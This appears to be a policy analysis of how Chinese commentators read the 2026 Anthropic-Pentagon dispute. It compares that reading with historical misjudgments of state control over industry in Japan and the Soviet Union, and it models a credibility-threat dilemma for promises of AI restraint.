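A more serious reading was that the state always prevails over a company's ethics. The business site TMTPost wrote that idealists like Anthropic were "destined to be crushed under the wheels of power". Other commentators gave the same account as the Atlantic Council, that Anthropic was undone by its own arguments. Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and in their view a government that hears AI described as a weapon will want to control it.

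Some commentators also cited a change in Anthropic's safety policy that February. The company would no longer automatically pause training when a model reached certain danger thresholds. The change is weak evidence of state power because the policy covered how Anthropic developed its models, not what the military could do with them. Competition with other labs explains it at least as well as state pressure does, so it better supports Chinese writers who blame capital rather than the state.

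The prediction that Anthropic would be crushed has not come true. The company lost its Pentagon business but filed for a stock market listing in October, and it has not agreed to the contract term that Hegseth demanded.

According to ChinaTalk, the most common interpretation was that the dispute exposed instability in American AI. One outlet in the Atlantic Council's survey wrote of "chaos at the heart of US tech governance". The state-affiliated news site The Paper noted that more than 550 Google and OpenAI employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic, and TMTPost predicted the end of the alliance between Washington and Silicon Valley. Rosen found state-affiliated writers citing the dispute as proof that military-civil fusion gives China an advantage. They thought China had settled years ago that companies do not set limits for the army.

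China has settled less than these writers suggest. In February 2025 the *People's Daily* published an article by the scholar Zhu Qichao that treated responsibility for an autonomous weapon's mistakes as an open problem. Beijing may have decided that the Party and the army will make the rules, but not what those rules should be.

The claims of disorder and of state supremacy are also hard to reconcile. If Washington always got its way, it would probably not need a public fight with a supplier, and if the fight shows that nobody is in charge, it is poor evidence that American companies serve the state. A writer can use either claim to criticise the United States, which Chinese media had an obvious interest in doing.

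### Turning the charge of compelled access around

American officials often warn that Chinese law can force companies to help the state. Chinese commentators asked why anyone should trust American AI if Washington can demand the same help from American companies. The researcher Gao Lingyun called national security "a political tool" for making enterprises serve the government's interests, according to the Atlantic Council.

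State media also made this argument to foreign readers. In *The fight to control AI*, published in the English-language magazine *Beijing Review*, Alvarez (2026) warned that Washington might force private AI companies to become "extensions of state power". In *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic*, published in *China Daily*, Yang Ran (2026) quoted two university researchers. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua said that punishing a company for its safeguards teaches others to "prioritize contracts over constraints". Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan feared that forced militarisation would blur the line between commercial and military work and make security reviews "purely cosmetic". Americans make similar criticisms of China's military-civil fusion.

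The comparison is fair up to a point. The Pentagon went far beyond declining to buy a product, and other companies will have noticed. But it was trying to change the terms of a contract, and it never got the unrestricted use it wanted from Anthropic. Judge Lin's March order, Alvarez's best evidence that Washington had overreached, is also evidence that an American company can get a court to restrain the government. A user of a Taiwanese stock forum, quoted by ChinaTalk, asked whether Liang Wenfeng would dare tell the PLA which uses of DeepSeek were off limits, and no public case suggests that he could.

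Washington may have stronger tools that it did not use. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president require companies to put government orders first. Nobody has tested in court whether the law could force a lab to retrain a model to do something the lab had trained it to refuse.

### Red lines in both directions

Xinzhi Observatory, a column on the nationalist Chinese site Guancha, rejected the idea that Anthropic's conduct was hypocritical or that the company served Washington. It argued that Amodei worries mainly about powerful AI without constraints, rather than any particular country, and that this is why Anthropic both accuses Chinese labs of distillation and refuses the Pentagon's demands. The column said Anthropic "draws red lines in both directions", but acknowledged that the company's accusations have contributed to America's campaign against Chinese technology.

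The column's account explains the evidence better than the claim that Anthropic is an instrument of the state. An obedient company would have signed the contract, and one that cared only about money would probably have signed it too. The account may still be too generous to Anthropic, whose beliefs about China also suit its business.

Chinese readers have another reason to find Anthropic's red lines less impressive than Americans do. The company's rule on surveillance protected only Americans. Rosen notes that neither Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon nor OpenAI's prohibited mass surveillance of foreigners. Even if Hegseth had accepted all of Anthropic's terms, the company would still have been free to help American intelligence agencies monitor people in China.

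### Contracts, wars and closed doors

Chinese authors have plenty of other evidence of ties between American labs and the government. Yang Ran points to reports that American forces had already used Claude in Venezuela and Iran, even though its maker, Anthropic, is known for refusing some military work. The same article notes that OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks shortly after Trump banned Claude.

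OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" clause that Anthropic had refused. According to Rosen, OpenAI reportedly negotiated limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and agreed to place engineers with security clearances inside the Pentagon. The contract is secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much these limits restrict the military.

Vincent reported that in September officials described the first wide use within the Pentagon of frontier models tuned for military work. If the labs did the tuning themselves, they are working more closely with the Pentagon than DeepSeek has been publicly shown to work with the PLA. Neither this cooperation nor the PLA's contracts are evidence that a government compelled the companies to help.

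Chinese analysts also often cite Anthropic's treatment of Chinese customers. In September 2025 the company barred Chinese-controlled firms from using its models, wherever the firms operated. ChinaTalk reports that the ban had already caused bad feeling before the distillation dispute. It makes little difference to a customer who loses access whether the lab or the government made the decision, but it matters a great deal when judging government control. Anthropic announced the ban as its own policy, and it fits what Amodei has long said about China, so it is better evidence that the company agrees with Washington than that it obeys Washington.

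Cai Cuihong describes a less direct way the companies serve American policy. In her interview with Guancha.cn, she says the second Trump administration wants other countries to adopt a full set of American AI technology, from chips and models to standards. Companies that want foreign customers don't need orders to help with that. She also expects Washington to be able to push Chinese models out of the American market without a formal ban, by making American firms fear legal liability or the loss of government contracts.

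### Whether the two Chinese views contradict each other

Chinese writers who blame capital for an unrestrained American AI industry and those who call the labs instruments of the state often have different powers in mind. The first group mostly means that Washington does not stop companies from doing harm or racing ahead, while the second mostly means that Washington can get the companies to work for its army or against China. The two descriptions do conflict when they concern the same power over the same companies at the same time.

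Together, these views suggest that the American government has a lot of power to direct its labs but little to stop them. The events of 2026 suggest nearly the reverse, at least when a lab disagrees with the government. In February, the Pentagon threatened Anthropic's business but could not get the company to delete two restrictions from a contract. Many foreigners took the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June as proof that Washington holds a "kill switch", according to a commentary from Stanford University.

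The combined view is more convincing when applied to the whole industry. The Pentagon did not need Anthropic's consent because OpenAI was willing to supply it. A government needs only one capable lab to agree to equip its army, but it needs every lab to comply if it promises that nobody will train a certain kind of model. The same companies could therefore be a dependable source of military technology and still be very hard to restrain. PLA planners may be focusing on the supply of technology, and Chinese diplomats on the difficulty of restraint.

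Timing also explains some of the disagreement. Several of the strongest Chinese statements that capital rules American AI date from 2025, before the US government had blacklisted one lab or forced models off the market. Cai thinks officials have much wider discretion in Trump's second term than they had under Biden, and use it to make deals. But the two views overlap in time. PLA researchers saw DeepMind as an extension of American power in 2016, and a DeepSeek engineer's warning about Anthropic's private power spread across Chinese social media in September 2026, after the government had shown it could shut off the company's models.

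Nothing a lab does could contradict some of this commentary. A lab that cooperates with the Pentagon is seen as a tool, one that refuses and suffers for it as proof that the state always wins, and one that refuses and survives as proof that capital is out of control. Cai's account of mutual dependence is easier to test because she expects the balance to vary with the issue and the department. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, for example, worry most about worst cases, while the Commerce Department also worries about American companies losing foreign markets.

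The hardest test of both Chinese views would be an order to every American lab to give up something the US military wanted. The NSA's request for a pause in cryptography research is the closest public case because it went to several labs at once, but the security agencies themselves wanted that pause.

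## Japan Inc., the Soviet Union and earlier misjudgments of state and industry

Governments tend to see a rival's behaviour as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than it is. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, proposed this in a 1968 article and developed it in his book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). This tendency can lead an observer to mistake a company's choice for a government's decision. Americans often made that mistake about Japan, and both superpowers made versions of it during the Cold War. But some rivals do run secret state programmes behind civilian fronts, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons.

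### Why observers make this mistake

Jervis attributes much of the error to unfamiliarity. Officials know about the quarrels, delays and misunderstandings behind their own government's policies, but they see only the finished policies of a rival. They look for a single purpose to explain those policies, even though they know that no single purpose would explain their own government's. People also dislike leaving events unexplained, so they fit accidents and disobedience into the pattern.

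In the late 1880s, Germany and the United States were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy.

The same habit appears outside foreign policy. Jervis cites research on labour disputes suggesting that managers and unions may each wrongly believe the other side takes its orders from headquarters. In the US House of Representatives, Democrats and Republicans each tended to think the other party was more disciplined, and they could not both have been right. These examples make the tendency plausible, but they do not measure how common it is. They also help little in judging a particular rival, which may be as centralised as it looks.

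The opposite mistake, which intelligence analysts call mirror-imaging, is to assume that a rival's system works like one's own. One explanation of Neville Chamberlain's policy towards Germany is that the British prime minister, a former businessman, could not believe Hitler was fundamentally different from him, and so assumed that Hitler also wanted peace. Joseph Kennedy, the American ambassador in London, had run the agency that regulates the US stock market, and he attributed German aggression to Germany's weak economy. Jervis notes that many other prominent Britons of the 1930s held views that their backgrounds would not predict, which weakens the argument about Chamberlain's background.

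The two mistakes can lead an American observer of China to opposite conclusions. Perceived centralisation makes every lab look like a branch of the party-state, while mirror-imaging makes it seem that a Chinese founder could take the government to court. For a Chinese observer of the US, the two can reinforce each other, because someone used to a ruling party that can summon any founder may assume that the White House can do the same.

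### Japan Inc. and the trade ministry

In the 1970s and 1980s many Americans explained Japan's growth by describing the country as "Japan Inc.", a single company with the government as its head office and firms such as Toyota and Hitachi as its divisions. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) supposedly decided which industries would grow. A 1972 Commerce Department guide for businessmen helped to popularise the phrase.

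Chalmers Johnson, an American political scientist, gave a more careful account in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982). He thought MITI mattered a great deal, and called Japan a "developmental state", one that tries to build particular industries rather than only police the market. But in his history the ministry had to work with private companies that competed hard against each other. Japan had tried letting cartels run industries and, around the Second World War, direct state control. Johnson thought the later system of cooperation worked better than either because officials could set goals while companies remained privately owned and managed.

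MITI's power also changed over time. In the 1950s, companies needed its approval to spend scarce foreign currency on imported machines and technology. As Japan opened its trade in the 1960s, MITI came to rely more on "administrative guidance", which had no legal force but came from officials who could still cause problems for a company.

Some companies ignored advice from Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI). In the early 1960s MITI sought a law that would help it limit the number of carmakers. Honda, then known for motorcycles, hurried its first cars to market in 1963, and parliament did not pass the bill. In 1969 Mitsubishi announced a joint venture with the American carmaker Chrysler, which disrupted MITI's plan to organise the industry around Toyota and Nissan.

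Sumitomo Metal was less successful in resisting MITI. In 1965 the steelmaker refused to cut its output by as much as the ministry wanted, but it largely gave way after officials threatened to restrict its imports of coking coal. MITI could therefore stop a determined company when the ministry controlled something the company needed immediately. With Honda and Mitsubishi, MITI tried and failed to reorganise an industry, which is closer to directing companies than to stopping them.

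The statistics are also hard to reconcile with the idea that the Japanese government picked winning industries. *Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan (1955-1990)* (Beason and Weinstein, 1993) compared how fast industries grew with how much help they received, such as cheap loans, subsidies, tax relief and protection from imports. A disproportionate share of the help went to slow-growing industries and to those that did not become more efficient as they expanded. One likely reason is that workers and owners in declining industries lobby for help. The paper found no evidence that the policies raised productivity.

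The economist Douglas Irwin draws a similar conclusion in a passage quoted by the free-market blog Cafe Hayek (*Quotation of the Day*, 2017). He argues that cars and consumer electronics, Japan's greatest export successes, did not get the extensive support that steel and chemicals did, and that MITI failed notably in computers and biotechnology. This gives the market a little too much credit, because Japan sheltered its carmakers from imports and foreign investors for years, and a joint research project that MITI organised in the late 1970s probably helped Japanese companies overtake American ones in memory chips. Averages for whole industries can also hide a well-chosen project.

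The Americans who worried about Japan were right that its companies were winning. They gave the ministry too much of the credit.

### The Fifth Generation project

In 1982 MITI began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers, which would reason from stored knowledge and eventually converse in ordinary language. It set up a research institute in Tokyo with researchers on loan from the big electronics companies. The machines were to use many processors at once to work through chains of logical rules.

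Many Americans took the plan as a forecast. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan could take the lead in computing and urged a national response. American computer and chip companies had already formed a research consortium, MCC, under Bobby Ray Inman, a former head of the National Security Agency. Congress relaxed antitrust law in 1984 to reduce the legal risk of such joint research. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started a programme called Strategic Computing in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. Its officials cited the Japanese project when they asked Congress for money.

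MITI spent roughly $400 million on the project. Its institute built working parallel machines and trained a generation of researchers, but it fell far short of its original goals. Ordinary commercial computers improved so quickly that the specialised ones lost their advantage, and companies saw little reason to turn the results into products. In 1992 MITI offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners.

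The project is a good example of why Ding criticised readers of China's 2017 AI plan for treating an ambition as an achievement. MITI could start and staff a project, but it could not make the companies want the result. The American response also made the United States look more like the Japan that Americans imagined, with public money and rival companies sharing a laboratory. A Japanese observer could easily have seen MCC, run by a former intelligence chief, as proof of an "America Inc."

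### A promise about private chipmakers

American chipmakers had accused Japanese ones of dumping, meaning selling abroad at unfairly low prices. In a 1986 agreement with Washington, the Japanese government promised to monitor export prices and encourage its companies to buy more foreign chips, a promise that depended on those companies.

MITI pressed the chipmakers to cut production, but cheap Japanese chips kept reaching other Asian countries, partly through independent traders. In April 1987 President Reagan put 100% tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese electronics, citing Japan's failure to keep the agreement. An American who believed in Japan Inc. would have seen the continued dumping as bad faith, because a ministry that ran the industry could have stopped it. An observer who had read Johnson would have considered that MITI might be trying and failing. The tariffs may have made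 sense either way, since they gave both the ministry and the companies a reason to comply.

### American views of Soviet military industry

In the Soviet Union the state owned the arms factories, so Americans had far better grounds for seeing government and industry as one. Some went further and saw a single plan behind every Soviet weapon. In 1976 a panel of outside experts known as Team B reviewed the CIA's estimates of Soviet strategy. It accused the agency's analysts of mirror-imaging by attributing American ideas about deterrence to Soviet leaders. The panel also made some bad errors. When it found no evidence that the Soviet navy had a new way to detect submarines without sound, it suggested that such a system might already be in service.

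Specialists had warned against this kind of reasoning. Jervis cites a 1966 paper by Andrew Marshall, who later ran the Pentagon's office for long-term military comparisons. Marshall complained that Western explanations of Soviet forces ignored bargaining inside the Soviet government.

Later evidence supports Marshall. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) draws on interviews that John Hines and colleagues held with former Soviet planners between 1990 and 1993. General Andrian Danilevich, who had worked on strategy for the General Staff, recalled that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, took little interest in military questions and left them to the defence minister. Another analyst said the military defined the threat and chose the weapons to meet it, without serious challenge from politicians. Hines and his colleagues concluded that personalities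 mattered at least as much as competition between institutions, and had more immediate influence than expert analysis.

Rival Soviet weapons designers lobbied hard. In 1969, Vladimir Chelomei and Mikhail Yangel fought so bitterly over the next long-range missile that colleagues called it a civil war. The leadership approved both designs, partly because nobody wanted to disappoint a powerful designer. An analyst in Washington could have seen the two new missiles as a deliberate drive for superiority.

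Former officials interviewed around the time of the Soviet collapse had reason to blame others for the waste, so their accounts may exaggerate the disorder. Bargaining also did not make the missiles less dangerous or let factories refuse to stop production. A government can plan its arms industry badly and still be able to shut part of it down. In the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to scrap an entire class of weapons, and the Soviet Union destroyed them.

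### Soviet views of American arms makers

Soviet ideology included a ready explanation of American policy, the theory of state-monopoly capitalism. In this view, arms companies wanted contracts, and politicians invented threats to justify them. Soviet writers liked to quote President Eisenhower, who had warned in 1961 about the influence of a "military-industrial complex".

Some Soviet specialists doubted that arms makers fully controlled American policy. Scholars at the institute for American studies in Moscow, which Georgy Arbatov founded in 1967, distinguished "realistic" politicians from those tied to the arms industry, and thought the realists sometimes won. Soviet leaders also signed arms control agreements with American presidents, which would have made little sense if they thought Lockheed or Boeing had the final say.

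The history of the B-1 bomber fits the more careful view. President Carter cancelled its production in 1977 despite heavy lobbying by the manufacturer and its supporters in Congress, and President Reagan revived it four years later. The industry had considerable influence, but the decision depended on who was president. Censorship makes it hard to judge how many Soviet officials privately held each view, as it does with Chinese scholars today.

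### Soviet doubts about the end of American biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, though no treaty required it. The army destroyed its stocks in front of journalists and converted its laboratories to other work. In April 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development and production of these weapons but contained no system of inspection.

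Jervis observed that when governments do not hide their intentions, they tend to assume others can see them. Nixon's announcement shows how that assumption can be wrong. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a delegation to former weapons laboratories that were becoming a cancer research centre, and complained that the visit was superficial. According to Zilinskas, a reporter for *Science* wondered whether the visitors suspected that the weapons work was continuing.

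Former Soviet weapons scientists later told Zilinskas and his co-author, Milton Leitenberg, that they had to attend briefings by the KGB, the security service. The KGB told them that the Americans were still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some of the scientists found this crude. In the version of this claim that Zilinskas describes, Washington had closed its government laboratories but cleverly moved the forbidden projects to universities and to biotechnology and chemical companies.

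That suspicion was almost impossible to disprove, because visits can confirm that an army laboratory is empty but can't rule out secret work somewhere in a large private industry. According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Soviet intelligence had a long time to look and never found a place where the work could have been happening.

It is less clear who believed the story. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the American programme was over, and may not have told people further down. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped generals and arms makers win funding. The officials who repeated the claim about hidden American work may therefore have included sincere believers, people misled by their own side, and people who wanted a bigger budget.

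The United States made matters worse by deceiving the Soviets about its weapons research. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to report that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) links the deception to Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who was working for the Americans. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of the messages only in early 1971, and the operation stopped by the middle of that year.

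So part of the American government was undermining the president's policy without his advisers' knowledge. A Soviet analyst who assumed that Washington was well coordinated would instead have concluded that if a trusted secret source contradicted the president, the president was probably lying.

Accounts differ on how much the deception mattered, even within Leitenberg's own work. In a 2012 book, he and Zilinskas wrote that it might have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of the book, makes the more cautious claim that the deception may have reinforced a belief Soviet officials already held. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not influenced the decision to violate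 the treaty. He had interviewed former officials and scientists, and the Communist Party documents he had seen never mentioned the deception.

Those documents date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision, so what they omit is weak evidence. A good alternative explanation is lobbying by Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist with access to Brezhnev. He wanted money for genetic engineering, in which Soviet science was far behind, and reportedly said that the Party would pay nothing for ten new medicines but would fully support one weapon. He needed officials to fear what Americans might do with the new science, but he did not need proof that they were doing it. The deception could have helped his case without being decisive.

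### The programme that outsiders missed

At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, Soviet leaders approved a huge expansion of their own biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a new organisation that looked civilian. The programme came to include 40 to 50 research and production sites. Soviet officials suspected American companies of hiding weapons work, which was roughly what their own government was doing. Their suspicion may be an extreme case of mirror-imaging.

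Western intelligence about the Soviet biological weapons programme was poor in the 1970s. From 1984, Washington accused Moscow in every annual report of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, but it learned the scale of the programme's civilian side only in 1989, when the head of one of the laboratories defected and revealed it. Anyone who had treated Biopreparat as an ordinary civilian organisation would have been badly wrong, so the case is the best historical support for Americans who distrust civilian labels in China.

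In April 1992 President Boris Yeltsin of Russia decreed an end to work that broke the Biological Weapons Convention. Leitenberg (1996), in *Biological Weapons Arms Control*, quotes American officials who said two years later that his decrees had "not filtered down to the working levels". The officers who had run the weapons programme advised Yeltsin to continue it, and he left them in their jobs. Leitenberg thinks Yeltsin was inept and uninterested, so it is hard to tell whether he lacked the power to enforce his decrees or did not try hard enough. Either way, state ownership of the laboratories did not guarantee that a president's public promise would take effect.

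Inspections helped only in part. In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's non-military biological sites. Russian officials had already seen an army laboratory in Maryland and a vaccine plant working under a Pentagon contract. In 1994 Russian inspectors visited a Pfizer site. American officials handled that visit badly, and drug companies, worried about their trade secrets, pressed for weaker inspections under a proposed addition to the treaty. The US government rejected the whole proposal in 2001, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories.

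### How far the comparisons apply to AI

In *The US and China are driven by their own insecurities*, Browne (2026) thinks Washington has a history of exaggerating its rivals, and cites Ryan Hass, a former White House adviser, who says Americans now see China as "10-feet-tall". These judgments concern a rival's strength more than the state's control over its firms. Chinese AI models may be as good as American officials fear even if no ministry designed the strategy behind them, as was true of Japanese cars.

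| | Japan, 1970s–1980s | Soviet Union | China in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation to the United States | Ally under American military protection | Military rival with little trade | Military rival and major trading partner |
| Main owners of the companies | Private shareholders and banks | The state | Mostly private, with some state investors |
| Open refusal of a government demand | Possible, and sometimes successful | Very dangerous | Very risky |
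| Foreigners' access to evidence | Free press, public debates, interviews | Very little until the late 1980s | Company records and some reporting, within censorship |

Honda's success in defying MITI is poor evidence that DeepSeek could defy the Party, because Honda operated in a democracy with independent courts and an opposition press. Japan is still the most tempting comparison because its companies were private and competed with each other, as China's labs do. Japan was also a US ally, which limited the harm a misjudgment could do. Americans who overestimated MITI risked wasting money or starting a trade dispute, while an American who underestimates the party-state's hold on a lab might miss a military threat. Jervis accepts that erring on the side of suspicion can be reasonable when misplaced trust would do more harm than an unnecessary arms race.

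The Soviet Union is a closer parallel to China than Japan is in politics and secrecy, but its weapons designers worked only for the state. Chinese labs also have to please users, investors and foreign developers, so they have interests separate from the state's, and outsiders have more evidence to work with. Soviet scientists could hide a biological weapons laboratory inside a vaccine plant, but while a frontier lab might hide a training run, it could hardly hide the data centre.

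The closest precedent for Chinese doubts about American promises is the Soviet reaction to Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. American AI labs are private, but many of them work for the Pentagon, so a Chinese official could suspect any of them of continuing work that Washington had renounced. Nixon's promise was simpler to keep, because the army owned the weapons and its laboratories reported to him. A president who promised that American companies would not train a certain kind of model would be speaking for people who do not work for the government.

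## Why control makes a promise more credible and a rival more threatening

A president who promised restraint on behalf of private AI companies would have to show that the companies obey the government. A Chinese official who saw the proof might trust the promise more and also worry more, because companies that obey an order to stop might also obey an order to build weapons. This is the credibility–threat dilemma, and Beijing faces it too. The reasoning goes like this:

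1. A rival will rely on a promise of restraint only if it expects the companies to comply.
2. It doubts that they will hold back on their own, so it looks for signs that the government could make them.
3. Those signs also suggest that the government could make the companies do other things, including military work.
4. The rival does not know what the government really wants.
5. The same evidence therefore makes the promise more credible and the companies more threatening.

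The argument is weakest where it infers that a government able to stop companies can also direct them, since a government can be good at one and bad at the other. Observers still make this inference. When Chinese regulators blocked Ant's share sale in 2020, they showed that Beijing could stop one of the country's most powerful companies, and a promise of restraint depends on that kind of power. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025), an Oxford thesis, lists the blocked sale among the measures that convinced foreigners that Chinese companies could not be separated from the state.

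### Two similar problems

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another state less secure. If a country buys missiles for defence, its neighbour cannot be sure of the purpose and buys missiles too, leaving both worse off. The alarm in that case comes from new weapons or technology, but the credibility–threat dilemma can arise without either. China could look more dangerous after showing that its AI labs follow government orders, even if its labs, chips and models had not changed.

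A rival's response to state control can make that control look stronger. If Washington reacted to a show of Chinese control by tightening chip exports, Chinese labs would depend more on state-subsidised chips and look even more like parts of the state.

The political scientist Reid Pauly studies a different problem. When one state threatens another, the target has to believe that it will suffer if it refuses the demand and that it won't if it agrees. The second belief depends on what Pauly calls coercive assurance. The Watson Institute's *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024) summarises his article, which uses the nuclear negotiations with Iran as its case. He argues that strengthening a threat can weaken the assurance. For example, a president who asks Congress to write sanctions into law makes them more frightening but may lose the power to lift them. In 2017 Congress limited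 the president's ability to lift sanctions on Russia.

In Pauly's account, a state wants its target to be afraid, whereas a government promising restraint would prefer to frighten nobody. A state that can overrule its allies and its legislature is also more reassuring to the target of its threat, because it can call off the punishment. Control over AI companies has a more mixed effect, since it makes a government's promise of restraint more credible but also makes the government a more threatening rival.

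Goldstein and Salib's plan to threaten China with trade restrictions would work only if Chinese leaders believed that Washington would drop the restrictions if they agreed, and that American labs would slow down as well.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a rival makes four estimates about a government and its AI companies, each between 0 and 1:

- *r* is the chance that the government really wants restraint.
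- *s* is its power to stop the companies.
- *d* is its power to direct them.
- *v* is the chance that the companies would hold back without being forced.

The rival could then calculate two things:

expected compliance = *rs* + (1 − *s*)*v*

threat = (1 − *r*)*d*

Compliance occurs if the government wants restraint and can impose it (*rs*), or if the government cannot impose anything but the companies hold back anyway, (1 − *s*)*v*. The threat is the chance that the government does not want restraint and can direct the companies' work.

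With *r* = 0.6, *v* = 0.1 and both powers at 0.3, compliance is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25, and the threat is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The table shows how these results change with the estimates, keeping the chance of voluntary restraint at 0.1.

| Government wants restraint (*r*) | Power to stop (*s*) | Power to direct (*d*) | Expected compliance | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
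| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.81 |

When both of a government's powers over its firms rise together from 0.3 to 0.9, compliance more than doubles and the threat triples. When only the power to stop rises, the promise becomes just as credible, but the threat does not change. The dilemma therefore exists only to the extent that the two powers rise together, or that the rival thinks they do.

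The last two rows describe a rival that sees only a 10% chance that the government wants restraint. Greater control triples this rival's fear without increasing its confidence in the promise. A government that shows off its control to a deeply suspicious rival may therefore make matters worse.

The formulas leave out a lot, including voluntary restraint by companies that the government could stop but doesn't want to. Allowing for it changes compliance only slightly, to 0.26 in the first row and 0.59 in the second. A bigger problem is that the formulas use the same *r* for both the credibility of the promise and the threat from the labs. A government might sincerely want to ban models that help people make biological weapons and also want its labs to improve military drones. A rival could then trust the promise completely and still have good reason to fear the labs.

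Companies may also do military work willingly. Patell and Guest note that the US government could buy strategically important AI from companies that remain independent of it. Let *w* be the chance that a capable company would agree to do the work. The threat becomes (1 − *r*)(*d* + (1 − *d*)*w*). If *r* is 0.6 and *w* is 0.8, raising *d*, the power to direct, from 0.3 to 0.9 increases the threat only from 0.34 to 0.39. If a rival already expects American labs to sell to the Pentagon, evidence that Washington could force them to do so gives it little more to fear. The dilemma is then much milder for Washington than the simple formulas suggest, but only because the rival already feels threatened.

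### Whether a government can have one power without the other

Anthropic withdrew two models when Washington ordered it to but kept its limits on military use, which suggests that a government can be much better at stopping a lab than at directing it. Beijing forced Meta to give up Manus, but DeepSeek went back to training on Nvidia's chips after officials had encouraged it to use Huawei's. The Chinese cases point the same way, but they are weaker evidence, since officials may not have pressed DeepSeek very hard.

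Many of a government's tools can be used both to restrain a company and to direct it. An official who can withhold a licence can use that power to block a dangerous model or to demand a favour in return for approval. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk was formally a refusal to buy, but it followed an ultimatum about what the company's model should do. A government can also steer a company by forbidding enough activities that only one profitable option remains. If officials banned a lab from serving foreign customers and from releasing consumer products, its engineers might well end up working for the army.

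The power to stop AI work is easier to separate from the power to compel it when the law defines the first narrowly and a court can enforce the limits. A statute that only let an agency halt training runs above a certain size would give a rival little reason to fear forced military work. Informal pressure has no such limits, since a founder who stops a project because he is afraid of officials might start another for the same reason. This makes the problem harder for Beijing, which relies on informal pressure. Washington relies on it too, as when it got OpenAI to delay the wider release of GPT-5.6.

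It also matters which agency inspects the labs. To stop secret training, officials need to know what happens inside them, which is also useful to a military. A Chinese observer who learns that the National Security Agency examines unreleased American models could take this as a safety check or as an intelligence service choosing its next tools, and both could be true. A civilian inspectorate banned from sharing what it learns with the military would be less alarming if foreigners believed the ban was real.

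### Kot's evidence from American export controls

Kot's thesis is the most detailed study of how one side of this rivalry reacts to the other's control over its companies. Its central idea is distinguishability, or how easily a foreign observer can tell civilian from military use of a technology. Kot argues that this depends on the country as well as the technology, particularly on how far companies are subordinate to the state and how closely civilian and military industry are connected. Other scholars had mostly treated it as a property of the technology. The two country factors can vary separately, since a state-owned company might make only consumer goods and a private one only weapons, but in China they overlap a good deal because most leading arms makers are state-owned.

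The thesis traces American controls on exports to China since the Korean War, when Washington imposed a complete trade embargo. American officials assumed that anything China gained would help its army, so they did not try to tell civilian buyers from military ones. Telling the two apart hardly mattered in the 1980s either, because Washington wanted a stronger China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union and even sold it torpedoes and artillery-locating radar.

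The distinction between civilian and military buyers began to matter after 1989, when the United States stopped selling China arms because of the Tiananmen crackdown but American companies still wanted to sell it computers. Officials decided to treat the two kinds of buyer differently. Under rules from 1996, the limit on how powerful an American computer a Chinese user could buy without a licence was three and a half times as high for civilian users as for military ones.

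China's market reforms and American optimism made this policy look workable. In 1998 former president George H. W. Bush asked Premier Zhu Rongji how privatisation was going. Zhu explained that China was turning state enterprises into corporations, not selling them off. Bush replied that "we know what's going on". The anecdote supports Kot's view that distinguishability depends partly on the observer, who can see too much separation as well as too little.

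Under Xi Jinping, the Party strengthened its hold on private companies and promoted military-civil fusion, and American export controls widened. Kot collected the entries on the Commerce Department's Entity List and used a language model to sort them by the reason officials gave. Between May 2019 and March 2025, the number of Chinese entities listed for military uses rose from 132 to 712, an increase that made up about two-thirds of all Chinese additions. Officials mentioned military-civil fusion in the notices for 175 companies. In October 2022, Washington went further and restricted exports of advanced chips to any buyer in China.

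This timing fits the argument that Americans fear Chinese technology more when companies seem closer to the state, but it does not establish that one caused the other. Kot acknowledges that hostility could explain both, because officials who already see China as an enemy will tighten controls and stop believing that Chinese buyers are civilian. The 1950s embargo looks like an example. A good test would compare two equally hostile periods, with Chinese companies more independent of the state in one of them, but Kot doubts that such a pair exists.

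The Entity List is also imperfect evidence. It may have grown because American officials were looking harder. When they added Huawei in 2019, their main stated reason was that it had broken sanctions on Iran, and the Trump administration also wanted leverage in trade talks. Kot also uses the listings to measure both how officials saw Chinese companies and how strict the controls were, so the two measures were bound to rise together to some extent.

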